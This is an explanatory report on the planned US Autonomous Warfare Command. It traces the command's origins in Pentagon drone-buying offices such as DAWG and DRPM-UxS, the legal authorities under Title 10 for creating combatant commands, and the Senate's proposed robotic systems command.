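# The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command and the 2019 Space Command Precedent

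## What a combatant command is and what the Pentagon announced

The Autonomous Warfare Command (AUTOWARCOM) is a planned US military headquarters for drones and other robotic systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 at Marine Corps Base Quantico, Virginia, in a speech to junior officers and enlisted personnel. A four-star officer would lead it, and it would become the twelfth combatant command, one of the joint headquarters that direct American forces in operations. *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026), a news site's summary of the Pentagon's release, gives the goal as a "4-star functional combatant command by October 1, 2027".

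The command did not exist when Hegseth spoke, and it still does not in early December 2026. Some headlines obscured this, including Reuters' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026), which ran on 1 October, the day after the speech. Coverage from that date is probably why some accounts place the command's creation in October 2026. Peniston's (2026) headline, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, is more accurate. In September, Hegseth set up a team, Project Agincourt, to prepare the command over the following year. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon also needs legislation from Congress.

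The same speech launched Project Meridian, a 120-day study of future warfare led by Elon Musk, Palmer Luckey of the weapons maker Anduril, and former House Speaker Newt Gingrich.

### Who raises forces and who uses them

The United States separates raising military forces from using them. The military services (the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force) recruit people, train them and buy their equipment. Combatant commands plan and conduct operations with units from the services. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing on the chain of command, describes a combatant command as one with broad, continuing missions and forces from several services. The President appoints its commander, always a four-star general or admiral, and the Senate confirms the choice.

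The services divide their work largely by physical domain. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), the Army supplies forces for land, the Navy for the sea and the Air Force for air combat, while the Marine Corps works on land and at sea and the Space Force brings space operations into joint campaigns. Unmanned systems don't fit this division well because they include drones and robots in the air, on land, on water and under it, whether a remote operator or software controls them. Every service has reasons to buy its own, and no service is in charge of all of them.

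Suppose the Navy forms a unit to operate unmanned boats. The Navy recruits and trains the sailors and pays for both out of its own budget. While the unit trains at home, its orders come from the President through the defense secretary and the Secretary of the Navy, with the Navy's top admiral assisting the Navy secretary. This is because, under section 162 of Title 10 of the US Code, any unit not assigned to a combatant command stays with its own military department.

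Then the Pentagon assigns the unit to U.S. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East. Orders now pass from the President to the defense secretary and then directly to Central Command's four-star commander. The Secretary of the Navy is no longer in the operational chain. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, may transmit the orders but has no command authority. A service component command, which holds one service's forces inside a combatant command, sits between the Central Command commander and the boats. For the Navy in the Middle East, this is U.S. Naval Forces Central Command, which would give the boat unit its daily tasks.

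The sailors remain part of the Navy throughout. Money for operations typically also goes through the military department, in this case the Navy, to the component command. The Congressional Research Service could not find a public way for Congress to track how much money goes to a given combatant command.

This arrangement can make it hard to change the boats. If an enemy learned in the second week to jam their radio link, the crews would see the problem at once, and Central Command could press for a fix, since the needs of combatant commands influence what the Pentagon buys. But the Navy, which has other fleets and priorities, would manage the purchase. Hegseth presents AUTOWARCOM as a way to address this problem. At Quantico he promised to "fuse procurement with operations at scale", and he wants the command to have "service-like authorities", meaning powers over budget, buying, training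 and personnel that normally belong to a service.

The two jobs are separate for historical reasons. After the Second World War, the service chiefs had no formal command over the new combatant commands, but they kept executive and administrative responsibilities that let them influence ongoing operations. It remained partly unclear for decades whether the services or the combatant commanders were in charge, and some observers partly blamed this confusion for the military failures of the early 1980s, including the attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran in 1980 and the Marine deployment to Beirut in 1983. Congress responded with the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which established the present chain of command. A combatant command with a service's buying powers would blur the division again, this time by giving a command part of a service's job. Congress has, however, already given Special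 Operations Command and Cyber Command unusual legal authorities.

### The eleven existing commands

A geographic command covers a region, while a functional command covers a task worldwide. AUTOWARCOM would be a functional command. The names below come from the Defense Department's list, and their grouping into these two types comes from U.S. Africa Command's *What is a Combatant Command?* (2025).

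| Command | Kind | Region or task |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Africa Command | Geographic | Africa |
| U.S. Central Command | Geographic | The Middle East |
| U.S. European Command | Geographic | Europe, with parts of the Middle East and Eurasia |
| U.S. Northern Command | Geographic | North America, with homeland defense as its first priority |
| U.S. Pacific Command | Geographic | From the waters off the US West Coast to India's western border |
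| U.S. Southern Command | Geographic | Central and South America |
| U.S. Cyber Command | Functional | Operations in computer networks |
| U.S. Space Command | Functional | Operations in, from and to space |
| U.S. Special Operations Command | Functional | The special operations forces of the services |
| U.S. Strategic Command | Functional | Detecting and deterring strategic attack |
| U.S. Transportation Command | Functional | Transport for the whole military |

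Pacific Command regained its old name on 16 June 2026 after eight years as Indo-Pacific Command, according to a notice from U.S. Pacific Command (2026). Material from those years uses the longer name. Breaking Defense's *Goodbye INDOPACOM* (2026) noted that the command's boundaries did not change. The executive branch can move such boundaries, as it did when the Pentagon transferred Israel to Central Command in 2021 and Greenland to Northern Command in 2025.

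Space Command, the newest of the eleven combatant commands, is hard to classify as geographic or functional. U.S. Africa Command counts it as functional, which makes six geographic commands and five functional ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) counted seven regional commands, which is correct only if outer space is a region. AUTOWARCOM would clearly be functional, because unmanned systems operate in every region and domain. Its equipment, and any forces it had, would therefore nearly always operate in an area that another four-star commander is already responsible for.

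Calling it the twelfth command also assumes that the other eleven will remain. Small Wars Journal's *Significant Overhaul Proposed for U.S. Combatant Command Structure* (2025) cited a Newsweek report that Pentagon officials were drafting a plan to cut the number of commands from eleven to eight. Northern and Southern Command would merge into one command for the Americas, and Central, European and Africa Command would come under a new "U.S. International Command". There were still eleven commands when Hegseth spoke at Quantico more than nine months later.

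### Sub-unified commands and two similar names

A sub-unified command is a joint headquarters one level below a combatant command. Its commander reports to the combatant commander, not directly to the defense secretary. Alaskan Command was a unified command from 1947 to 1975 and later became a sub-unified command, first under Pacific Command and then under Northern Command.

The difference in level matters here because in April 2026 Hegseth was still planning a sub-unified command for autonomous warfare. That same month, U.S. Southern Command announced a Southcom Autonomous Warfare Command to employ autonomous, semi-autonomous and unmanned platforms. DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon whether this was the sub-unified command Hegseth meant, and an official only referred its reporters to Hegseth's testimony to the House Armed Services Committee. Whatever its formal status, Southern Command's organization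 belongs to one geographic command, while AUTOWARCOM is to serve the whole military.

The Army is setting up a similarly named command, the Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (FASCOM). Scanlon (2026) reported in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* that a memo of 1 October, the day after the Quantico speech, directed the Army's vice chief of staff to establish it. A three-star general will lead FASCOM, and one of its first tasks will be to build autonomous systems for the corps, a large Army formation that controls several divisions, according to Lawrence (2026) in *Three-star will head Army's new autonomy command*. FASCOM is a service command, part of the system that prepares and equips forces, and its commander will rank one star below the head of the planned joint headquarters.

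### The approved mission

AUTOWARCOM has had an official mission since at least 30 November, the date of an internal memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its core mission is to "build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". It also aims to lead the department in autonomous warfare, bring industry and the joint force together, "operationalize adaptation", and supply lasting combat power, all while "winning the cost exchange".

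In Pentagon usage, scalable capabilities are ones that factories can make in very large numbers. The cost exchange compares what one side spends on an attack with what the other spends to stop it. If a defender fires a $1 million interceptor missile at a $20,000 drone, the drone's owner comes out ahead even when the missile hits. (These figures are illustrative.) A military that relies on small numbers of expensive weapons can lose the cost exchange even while winning most engagements. Reuters described the new command as part of a Pentagon push away from such weapons.

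Hegseth's argument at Quantico was mainly about adaptation. The lesson he took from Ukraine was the need for a "purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt", rather than that any one type of drone wins wars. In such a system, operators, engineers and entrepreneurs revise equipment in short cycles, and more of the money and decisions sit near front-line units. Operationalizing adaptation presumably means making that cycle a routine part of military operations. In the example of the jammed boats, the crews would work directly with the manufacturer on the new radio link, without waiting for the Navy's programme to schedule the fix.

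The command's mission is also broader than its name. An autonomous weapon system usually means a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The mission statement covers "unmanned" capabilities, which also include remotely piloted drones. Human pilots may therefore remotely control much of what AUTOWARCOM handles.

More strikingly, little of AUTOWARCOM's mission concerns directing forces. Building and sustaining equipment is a service's job under the division described above. The Defense Department lists Space Command's task as conducting operations in, from and to space, and AUTOWARCOM's mission contains nothing so direct. The phrase about combat power comes closest, but it doesn't specify who would use that power. The most similar existing commands are probably Transportation Command, which provides a capability that the other commands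 use, and Special Operations Command, which oversees specialised forces from several services.

### What remained unpublished in early December

The Pentagon has been clear about the commander's rank and the command's functional type and purpose. It has also kept the same target date, but has changed how it describes the milestone. In September the goal was a combatant command by 1 October 2027. Under the November memo, the command is to reach "initial operational capability" by that day, meaning it can carry out its basic tasks. A command can reach that point before it has much of its staff and many of its functions.

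No one has been publicly nominated as commander yet. The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice by 7 January 2027, and the Senate would then have to confirm the officer.

Vincent's reports on the speech and the memo don't give the location of AUTOWARCOM's headquarters or the size of its staff. Hegseth announced at Quantico that states would compete to host a large new base that would include autonomous systems, but the Pentagon's release describes the base as a separate initiative and does not identify it as a site for AUTOWARCOM.

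The largest gap concerns forces. In October Hegseth said that each service would set up a component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). Since service component commands consist of forces assigned to a combatant commander, this suggests that AUTOWARCOM will have at least some units of its own. FASCOM could in principle double as the Army's component. The Army already has one headquarters that works in both chains of command. Its new Western Hemisphere Command is to be the component for Northern and Southern Command and also to include Army forces in the United States under the Secretary of the Army. The full answer may never be public, because the Unified Command Plan, in which the Pentagon assigns missions and forces to the combatant commands, is classified.

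That assignment affects who would control the Navy's boat unit. AUTOWARCOM might own the unit and lend it to Central Command for operations. Two four-star commanders would then have a claim on the same boats, and the defense secretary would have to settle their disputes. Or the unit might stay with Central Command, as now, while AUTOWARCOM designed, bought and improved what the sailors use. The plan for component commands suggests the first arrangement, while the approved mission suggests the second. A mixture is also quite possible.

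## How a drone office became a planned four-star command

AUTOWARCOM's mission is mostly about equipment, partly because the plan grew out of offices that the Pentagon created to buy drones faster. Between June 2025 and September 2026, Hegseth gave those offices more and more control over programmes, contracts and money, but no authority to direct forces in an operation.

### The 2025 orders and the drone dominance memo

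President Trump signed two executive orders on drones on 6 June 2025. "Restoring American Airspace Sovereignty" dealt with defence against hostile drones. "Unleashing American Drone Dominance" directed the Pentagon to buy low-cost, American-made drones, put them into units and train with them. It also called for a report within 90 days on existing programmes that unmanned systems could replace at lower cost or with deadlier effect. Nine months later, Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, was still asking whether the Pentagon had submitted the report, according to the committee's hearing transcript, *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026).

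Hegseth followed up on 10 July with a memo, the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), that aimed to strengthen American drone manufacturers, arm combat units with cheap drones and train troops to fight with them. To do this, he removed rules and increased the number of buyers. Colonels and Navy captains could now buy and test drones on their own authority, for the first time according to Fox News. Hegseth also reclassified small drones as consumables because they "resemble munitions more than high-end airplanes" (Arms Control Association, *Pentagon Pursues ‘High-Low’ Approach to Drone Procurement*). Units can use up consumables and order more, as they do with ammunition.

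The services kept the lead on drones. According to Air Force Times' *Hegseth calls for extensive reforms to Pentagon drone-buying practices*, the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each had until September 2025 to create an active-duty formation solely to expand the use of small drones. Each also had to fund a programme office to buy drones quickly. Unit commanders could get equipment faster, but the Pentagon now had at least four sets of drone buyers and no one in charge of them all. Within a year, Hegseth was consolidating the services' drone programmes.

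The Pentagon did run one large purchase centrally, through the Drone Dominance Program. The program committed $1.1 billion to small one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves when they hit a target. Its senior adviser was Owen West, a Marine Corps veteran and former energy trader at Goldman Sachs. He was also the contact named on the July 2025 memo. West went on to direct the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's main link to commercial technology companies, and now leads the preparations for AUTOWARCOM.

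### What DAWG inherited from Replicator

The Pentagon already had a central drone initiative when Hegseth took office. Kathleen Hicks, deputy defense secretary under President Biden, had launched Replicator in 2023 to field thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025, all cheap enough to lose in combat. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Replicator seemed to have fielded only hundreds, though the exact number is classified. Current and former officials partly blamed turf wars inside the Pentagon. Defense One (2026) pointed to criticism from Congress and the lack of a permanent home or steady funding.

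Hegseth divided Replicator's work between two new bodies. One was Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (JIATF-401), which he ordered the Army to set up in late summer 2025 to deliver defences against drones. The task force came under the deputy defense secretary and took over Replicator 2, the counter-drone part of the initiative. It had stronger powers than earlier coordinating bodies, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Army to lead Joint Interagency Task Force 401* (2025).

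The attack drones went to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), inside U.S. Special Operations Command. The Pentagon told the Washington Times that the entire Replicator portfolio had moved there from DIU. That claim was probably too broad, because JIATF-401 had already taken the counter-drone work. DAWG also changed direction, and by December 2025 it was running war games and working on larger, longer-range attack drones, according to Breaking Defense's *‘It’s alive’* (2025). The article called it the Defense Autonomous *Working* Group. At the March 2026 hearing, Senator Roger Wicker, the committee's chairman, said that the Drone Dominance Program focused on drones under 20 pounds and that DAWG would lead on larger one-way attack drones and small unmanned boats.

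The move brought the initiative closer to the people who would use the equipment. DIU works mainly with companies, while Special Operations Command has its own operators and, unusually for a combatant command, legal authority to buy equipment for them. Lt. Gen. Francis Donovan, the command's vice commander, became DAWG's director, and Navy SEALs were heavily involved.

By March 2026 Maj. Gen. Steven Marks was running the group. In *On the American Small Drone Industrial Base*, Marks (2026) told senators that operators and engineers were working side by side on problems in the field, and he called DAWG a "proof of concept" for missions that span all the services. His written statement includes no delivery figures to back this up, and he was asking the committee for continued support.

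Marks's main foreign example, Russia's Rubicon unit, had a much broader role than his own organisation. Citing open-source reports, he said Rubicon centralises its buying, develops new tactics, trains its own operators and hunts artillery and supply hubs behind Ukraine's front lines. DAWG tested technology and connected operators with companies, but it was not a fighting unit and did not run most of the resulting programmes. DefenseScoop's *Hegseth* (2026) quoted Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, who called the group a "pathfinder" and expected the services to help carry out many of the programmes. This arrangement was to continue even though the Pentagon was requesting $54.6 billion for DAWG in fiscal 2027, up from $225.9 million the year before.

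### The sub-unified command promised in April 2026

On 29 April 2026, Hegseth proposed a body with more operational authority, telling the House Armed Services Committee, "We will shortly announce a sub-unified command for autonomous warfare."

Unlike DAWG, a sub-unified command can direct operations within the missions of the combatant command above it. Joint Special Operations Command, for example, works under Special Operations Command. A sub-unified command is also fairly easy to create. As MeriTalk explained, a combatant commander sets one up with the defense secretary's approval.

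Hegseth didn't name a parent command. Special Operations Command was an obvious candidate because it already housed DAWG. Southern Command was another because it had announced its own autonomous warfare command the week before. Donovan, DAWG's former director, by then led Southern Command and, according to Joint Base San Antonio, planned to draw on DAWG's expertise. But a headquarters under Southern Command would have had a regional mission, and Hegseth's testimony was about drones in future warfare generally.

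The promised command did not appear, unless Hegseth meant Southern Command's organisation. Two months later he created a management office instead, about three weeks after the Senate Armed Services Committee backed a provision on a full combatant command for robotic systems. Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Pentagon’s New Drone Czar* suggests the timing was unlikely to be a coincidence. Hegseth could plausibly have been trying to head off the Senate proposal, but he did not mention it in the memo that set up the office, and the timing alone can't show whether that was his aim.

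### One manager for most drone programmes

Hegseth signed the memo, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), on 29 June. (The Department of War is the administration's name for the Defense Department.) A direct reporting portfolio manager runs a group of related programmes and reports to the Pentagon's top leaders, bypassing most of the usual acquisition hierarchy. The Pentagon already had such managers for the Golden Dome missile defence project, for submarines and for several major Air Force weapons. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth creates autonomy czar to manage almost all drone efforts* (2026) suggested that the new office, DRPM-UxS, might be most like Golden Dome's, because both must combine programmes from several services.

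The manager's authority covered most kinds of unmanned system:

| Category | Under DRPM-UxS | Outside it, or shared |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Groups 1 to 3, from hand-launched drones up to about 1,320 pounds | Groups 4 and 5, the heavier aircraft |
| Surface vessels | All except one Navy programme | The Navy's medium unmanned surface vessel |
| Underwater vessels | Included | Shared with the portfolio manager for submarines |
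| Ground systems | Included | |
| Software | Autonomy, artificial intelligence and swarming | |
| Counter-drone systems | Defences against unmanned systems in every domain | |
| Support | Logistics, and the online marketplaces where units order drones | |

Hegseth also excluded every current "major defense acquisition program", a legal category for the Pentagon's most expensive projects. Inside Unmanned Systems listed the MQ-25 tanker, the MQ-4 Triton surveillance aircraft and the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft as explicit exclusions. The memo doesn't name them, but all three are too heavy for Group 3. The Pentagon therefore exaggerated when it announced the consolidation of "all" unmanned systems in a press release that appeared in Seapower's *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). The office received the cheaper systems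 that factories can mass-produce, while the services kept the large aircraft. Hegseth and his deputy could move systems into or out of the portfolio whenever they chose.

### Programmes, contracts and budgets

DAWG had depended heavily on the services to carry out its programmes. The DRPM-UxS manager could instruct the services and, on drone purchases, ranked below only the defense secretary and deputy secretary. The under secretary for acquisition, who normally oversees weapons buying, had to support the new office.

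The most important power was programme approval. A weapons programme passes through formal decision points, for example between development and production, and a "milestone decision authority" decides whether it may continue. Hegseth gave the DRPM-UxS manager this role for programmes in the portfolio. He used a provision of Title 10 that lets the secretary choose another official for complex or urgent programmes, and he kept the right to hand any programme back to a service. The manager could also halt the fielding of a system.

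The manager could choose which government contracting office handled a drone purchase, and that office had to put drone work first. The manager could also direct the services' contracting offices to use faster methods, such as "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from many ordinary procurement rules. If necessary, the manager could act as the senior procurement official. The office still could not make decisions that a statute reserves for someone else.

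The budget powers were considerable but less direct. While the services prepared their yearly budgets, the manager could order changes to their drone requests, in coordination with the service secretary concerned. The deputy defense secretary would settle disputes. During the year, the manager could direct the services to move money between drone programmes, but a shift that required formal reprogramming still had to go through the comptroller. The money stayed in the accounts of the services and other Pentagon organisations. This is probably the clearest difference between DRPM-UxS and a military service, which proposes and spends its own budget.

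If an enemy learned to jam the Navy boats' radio link, a Navy captain might have been able to buy and test a replacement for one unit under the July 2025 memo. DAWG could have brought the crews and engineers together to develop the replacement. The DRPM-UxS manager could approve the new radio for production, choose the contracting office and direct the Navy to find the money. The manager could also make the radio a common standard, so that the Army's and Marine Corps' systems worked with it.

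### DAWG and JIATF-401 under the new manager

DAWG and JIATF-401 survived, but their directors now also worked under the DRPM-UxS manager, who would oversee their missions and funding. The people and posts of both organisations stayed with their existing headquarters and employers.

JIATF-401, which had concentrated on small unmanned aircraft, became responsible for defences against unmanned systems in the air, on land and at sea. Hegseth required the manager's oversight of JIATF-401 to be consistent with section 199 of Title 10, but he attached no such condition to DAWG. Congress has presumably given the counter-drone task force a firmer legal footing than DAWG, which would make it harder for the Pentagon to absorb into another organisation.

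DIU's position was less clear. The Pentagon's press release listed it with DAWG and JIATF-401 among the bodies whose work on unmanned systems DRPM-UxS would direct, but in the memo Hegseth made DIU only the main point of contact between the new office and industry.

The services kept their own management. On 5 August the Navy created a portfolio manager for robotic and autonomous systems, covering requirements and buying across the Navy Department. The U.S. Navy's *Department of the Navy Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager* (2026) described the office as a partner to DRPM-UxS. A Navy drone programme could now have one manager in its own department and a more senior one in the Pentagon. This may work well if the Navy's manager carries out joint decisions, but it also gives the Navy a stronger office for contesting them.

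### The missing authority over forces

The memo allowed the DRPM-UxS manager to take control of people working on unmanned systems elsewhere in the Pentagon when necessary to coordinate the portfolio. Hegseth added that this authority "does not extend to the operational employment of military forces".

Strictly, that sentence applies only to the manager's power over other organisations' staff. But nothing else in the memo grants authority over operations, and the office could hardly have had any, because a portfolio manager has no place in the operational chain of command. Hegseth did tell the manager to "operationalize" unmanned systems and oversee the development of tactics, which could mean writing a manual on how to use a swarm of boats, but not sending the boats to the Gulf.

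Combatant commanders, who ran drone operations, also had little formal influence over the office. Hegseth created an executive board, chaired by the deputy secretary, to advise the office and discuss the main buying decisions. He named the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, two under secretaries and the secretaries of the military departments as members, but no combatant commander. The deputy secretary could add members. The office's manager did have to plan how to work with the combatant commands and coordinate with them on logistics.

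A combatant command could fill this gap by testing new equipment with its assigned forces in real operations and changing the next order based on what they learned. Its commander would deal with the other four-star commanders as an equal. A portfolio manager could get the jammed boats a new radio, while a commander with assigned boats could also decide how the crews should fight until it arrived. AUTOWARCOM's approved mission doesn't specify how much of this it will do.

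### The handover to Project Agincourt

DRPM-UxS seems to have spent its first three months without a publicly named director. On 1 July a Pentagon spokesperson wouldn't tell reporters whether the office had an interim head, according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth realigning DOD’s scattered unmanned and autonomy work under new drone boss*. Inside Unmanned Systems reported that the Pentagon still hadn't announced anyone by early August. West appears to be the first person the Pentagon publicly put in charge, though an interim director may have served unannounced.

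West was appointed on 30 September, the day of the Quantico speech. Hegseth gave him the existing DRPM-UxS portfolio and the job of preparing AUTOWARCOM through Project Agincourt. West took a leave of absence from DIU, and his deputy, Travis Metz, became its acting director (Vincent, 2026, *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’*). Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief petty officer who had led the development of unmanned boats and aircraft for a SEAL unit, became West's partner in leading Project Agincourt. Hegseth made West responsible for resources and scale, and Strasiser for operational problems and use in combat. West is a civilian and Strasiser is a senior enlisted sailor, so neither can be the four-star commander of the headquarters they are preparing.

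The handover also changed what Hegseth wanted from the office. In June he had emphasised faster production and fielding. *Bonnie Evangelista to lead drone buying on Pentagon's new DRPM-UxS team* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in a memo on 30 September he asked for a procurement system whose output was "not a particular drone, but the ability to adapt in combat". Evangelista, an experienced federal contracting official, describes her work there as "laying the foundation for the Autonomous Warfare Command". It is hard to tell from the public record where DRPM-UxS ends and Project Agincourt begins. West is chief executive of both, and they may share much of their staff.

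DRPM-UxS also appears to have stopped reporting to the deputy secretary. The June memo placed its director under Deputy Defense Secretary Stephen Feinberg. In early October an unnamed official told Vincent that West would report directly to Hegseth as the office's chief executive, and Vincent wrote in December that both West and Strasiser reported to him. The Pentagon has not published a revised memo, so Feinberg may still chair the executive board and settle budget disputes. In that case, West could answer to Hegseth on most matters but need Feinberg's decision when a service refused to change its budget. Reporting directly to Hegseth makes the office more like its intended successor, since a combatant commander also answers to the defense secretary.

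Some of the office's basic work may be unfinished. Hegseth required a list of every programme in the portfolio, with its costs, schedule and staff, within 90 days of the manager's appointment. Inside Unmanned Systems expected the list in late September, counting the 90 days from the memo. If they run from West's appointment, the list is due on 29 December 2026, about nine months before AUTOWARCOM is supposed to begin work.

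## Who can create a combatant command, and what Congress must supply

Trump could create AUTOWARCOM without a new law, because the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 left the decision to create a combatant command to the President. News reports often treat an act of Congress as a condition of the command's existence. Vincent wrote in December that a new unified combatant command "requires statutory authorization", and Weeks (2026), in *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’*, wrote that the Pentagon must secure congressional approval. Vincent is right in the narrow sense that a combatant command needs a basis in statute, but the 1986 act already provides one. Trump would still need Congress to give the command money, and to give it buying powers that outlast his administration, which together are much of what Hegseth wants for it.

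### The President's power under section 161

Under section 161 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the title on the armed forces, the President establishes combatant commands "to perform military missions" and decides their force structure. He acts through the defense secretary, with the advice and assistance of the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He doesn't need Congress's approval in advance.

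The president must notify Congress and provide a briefing within 60 days after establishing a command, except during hostilities or an imminent threat of them. Congress last changed this rule in December 2022, when it added the briefing to the existing notification requirement but did not give itself a say in the decision.

AUTOWARCOM must also meet Section 161's definition of a unified combatant command, which requires forces from at least two military departments. There are only three departments, since the Marine Corps belongs to the Department of the Navy and the Space Force to the Department of the Air Force. Navy boats and Marine Corps drones would therefore not be enough without, for example, an Army drone unit. Myers and Tucker reported that Hegseth has promised component commands from each service, which would easily meet the requirement. A headquarters that only designed and bought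 equipment would fit the definition less well, which is one legal reason to expect AUTOWARCOM to have some forces.

Presidents have used section 161 to both create and close combatant commands. Trump cited it in December 2018 when he ordered the creation of Space Command. Barack Obama cited it in January 2011 when he approved the closure of Joint Forces Command, whose work included joint experiments with new ways of fighting. Obama approved the closure even though Congress had passed a provision in 2003, section 167a of Title 10, on acquisition authority for the command in charge of such experiments. That section stayed in the code until 2018. If AUTOWARCOM rests on a presidential order alone, a later president can end it the same way.

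### The commander and the Senate

Section 164 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code gives combatant commanders their powers. A commander's main duties are to plan for the use of the armed forces, deter conflict and command forces as the secretary directs. The commander can organise and employ the command's units, set its internal chain of command, and direct military operations, joint training and logistics.

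These powers are broad, but they apply to forces assigned to the command. Under section 162, the defense secretary directs those assignments, and only he can authorise moving a unit from one combatant command to another, under procedures the President has approved. Hegseth could therefore move the Navy's boat unit from Central Command to AUTOWARCOM without asking Congress. The new commander could then decide how the crews trained and fought. Section 164 gives commanders some control over the resources and equipment within their commands, but its list of command functions does not include signing contracts with a boat builder or recruiting sailors.

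Congress can directly hold up the President's plan only over the choice of commander, because promotion to four stars requires Senate confirmation. Section 164 also requires the officer to have the joint specialty, a formal qualification for work across the services, and to have completed a full joint tour as a general or admiral. The President can waive these two experience requirements if he finds this necessary in the national interest, but he can't waive confirmation.

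Congress also limits the number of four-star officers. Sections 525 and 526 of Title 10 cap the generals and admirals on active duty, with a separate allowance for joint posts, including combatant commanders. AUTOWARCOM's commander must fit within those limits. This is probably a modest obstacle, because the Pentagon can free a place by downgrading another four-star post or leaving it empty, and the President can suspend the caps under section 527 during a declared national emergency.

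The Senate decides whether to confirm AUTOWARCOM's commander, but its approval is not needed to create the command. If senators refused to confirm anyone, AUTOWARCOM could still exist in law, with an acting head who ranked below the other combatant commanders.

### What the secretary can delegate

The defense secretary's own authority is a third source of power, alongside the President's order and an act of Congress. Hegseth used it in June 2026 to set up DRPM-UxS without new legislation.

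West and Strasiser, who lead Project Agincourt, evidently have this route in mind for AUTOWARCOM. According to Vincent, they wrote in their memo of 30 November that the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not legislate. The word "available" matters because a secretary can delegate only powers he holds.

Under this fallback, AUTOWARCOM would probably look like the current drone office with a four-star commander and some assigned units. Hegseth could let the commander approve a new radio for the boats and tell the Navy to pay for it, but the Navy would still hold the account. Similarly, Hegseth can order the services to create careers in robotics, and the memo set a deadline for this, but the services would run them.

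The next defense secretary could also cancel the delegated powers with a memo, and so could Hegseth if a service persuaded him that the arrangement was failing. A drone maker deciding whether to build a factory might reasonably trust such a buyer less than one whose powers are set by statute.

| What AUTOWARCOM needs | Who can supply it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Legal existence, a mission and a force structure | The President | Notice and a briefing to Congress within 60 days |
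| Units from the services | The defense secretary | The assignments must fit the President's force structure |
| Programme approval and direction of the services' drone purchases | The defense secretary, by delegation | He can delegate only his own powers, and a successor can withdraw them |
| A four-star commander | The President, with Senate confirmation | Legal caps on four-star officers |
| Money | Congress | An authorization bill does not provide it |
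| Permanent buying powers | Congress | They need a statute |
| Legal protection against closure by a later president | Congress | It needs a law requiring the command, beyond permission to create it |

Delegation helps least with money. Hegseth can redirect funds that Congress has already provided, within the rules on moving them, but he can't add to them. Myers (2026) reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that AUTOWARCOM's start-up money was to come from a reconciliation bill, a budget bill that can pass the Senate by simple majority, and that the bill's passage was in doubt.

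Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, which illustrate the last two rows of the table, are the only existing combatant commands with their own sections in the chapter of Title 10 on combatant commands. A president who wanted to abolish either would have to take those sections into account as well as section 161.

### The Senate committee's robotic command

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a similar section for robotic warfare on 11 June 2026, more than three months before Hegseth's speech at Quantico. Hegseth's last public plan at that time was the sub-unified command he had promised in April, so the public proposal for a full combatant command came from the Senate. The idea may still have begun in the Pentagon. DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026) quotes a committee staff member who told reporters that there had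 been "a long debate inside the Pentagon" about centralising unmanned systems.

The proposal, section 917 of the committee's version of the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), would create a United States Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, or RASCOM. The NDAA is the yearly law in which Congress sets defense policy. The committee approved the bill 18 to 9, and its chairman, Roger Wicker, formally reported it on 15 June. The bill's text, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), lists no separate sponsor for section 917.

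Section 917 would leave the decision to create RASCOM to the President, who "may establish under section 161" such a command. The Senate Armed Services Committee described the provision as "permitting the establishment" of RASCOM, and Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* also stressed that it was optional. The President already has the power to establish commands under section 161, so this permission adds little. Section 917 matters because of the duties and powers that would follow once he established the command.

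In sections 911 to 916 of the same bill, the committee used binding language, writing that the President "shall" establish the six geographic commands, each under a four-star officer. Those sections would make it much harder to merge Northern and Southern Command, which Pentagon officials reportedly considered doing in 2025. RASCOM would have no such protection. Section 917 doesn't even set its commander's rank; committee staff said in a briefing that it would be a four-star post.

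RASCOM's commander would be responsible for whatever work on robotic systems the secretary assigned, including preparing forces, joint training, common standards and doctrine. The definition of those systems includes unmanned craft, autonomy software and defences against drones. The committee left out space systems, autonomous cyber tools, nuclear command and control, and the sensors and warning systems used for missile defence.

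Section 917 also contains fairly detailed answers to questions that the Pentagon has left open about AUTOWARCOM:

| Question | Answer in section 917 |
|---|---|
| Who supplies the forces? | The Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force each set up a component command, with its own career paths, promotion tracks and training |
| Who commands them in a region? | Normally the regional commander. RASCOM takes control only if that commander hands it over or the secretary orders it |
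| How does RASCOM work with the other commands? | It sets up and pays for a sub-unified command under the operational control of each geographic command |
| What can it buy? | Limited quantities for experiments, testing and first fielding, at up to $20 million a contract, and priced items from the services' marketplaces |
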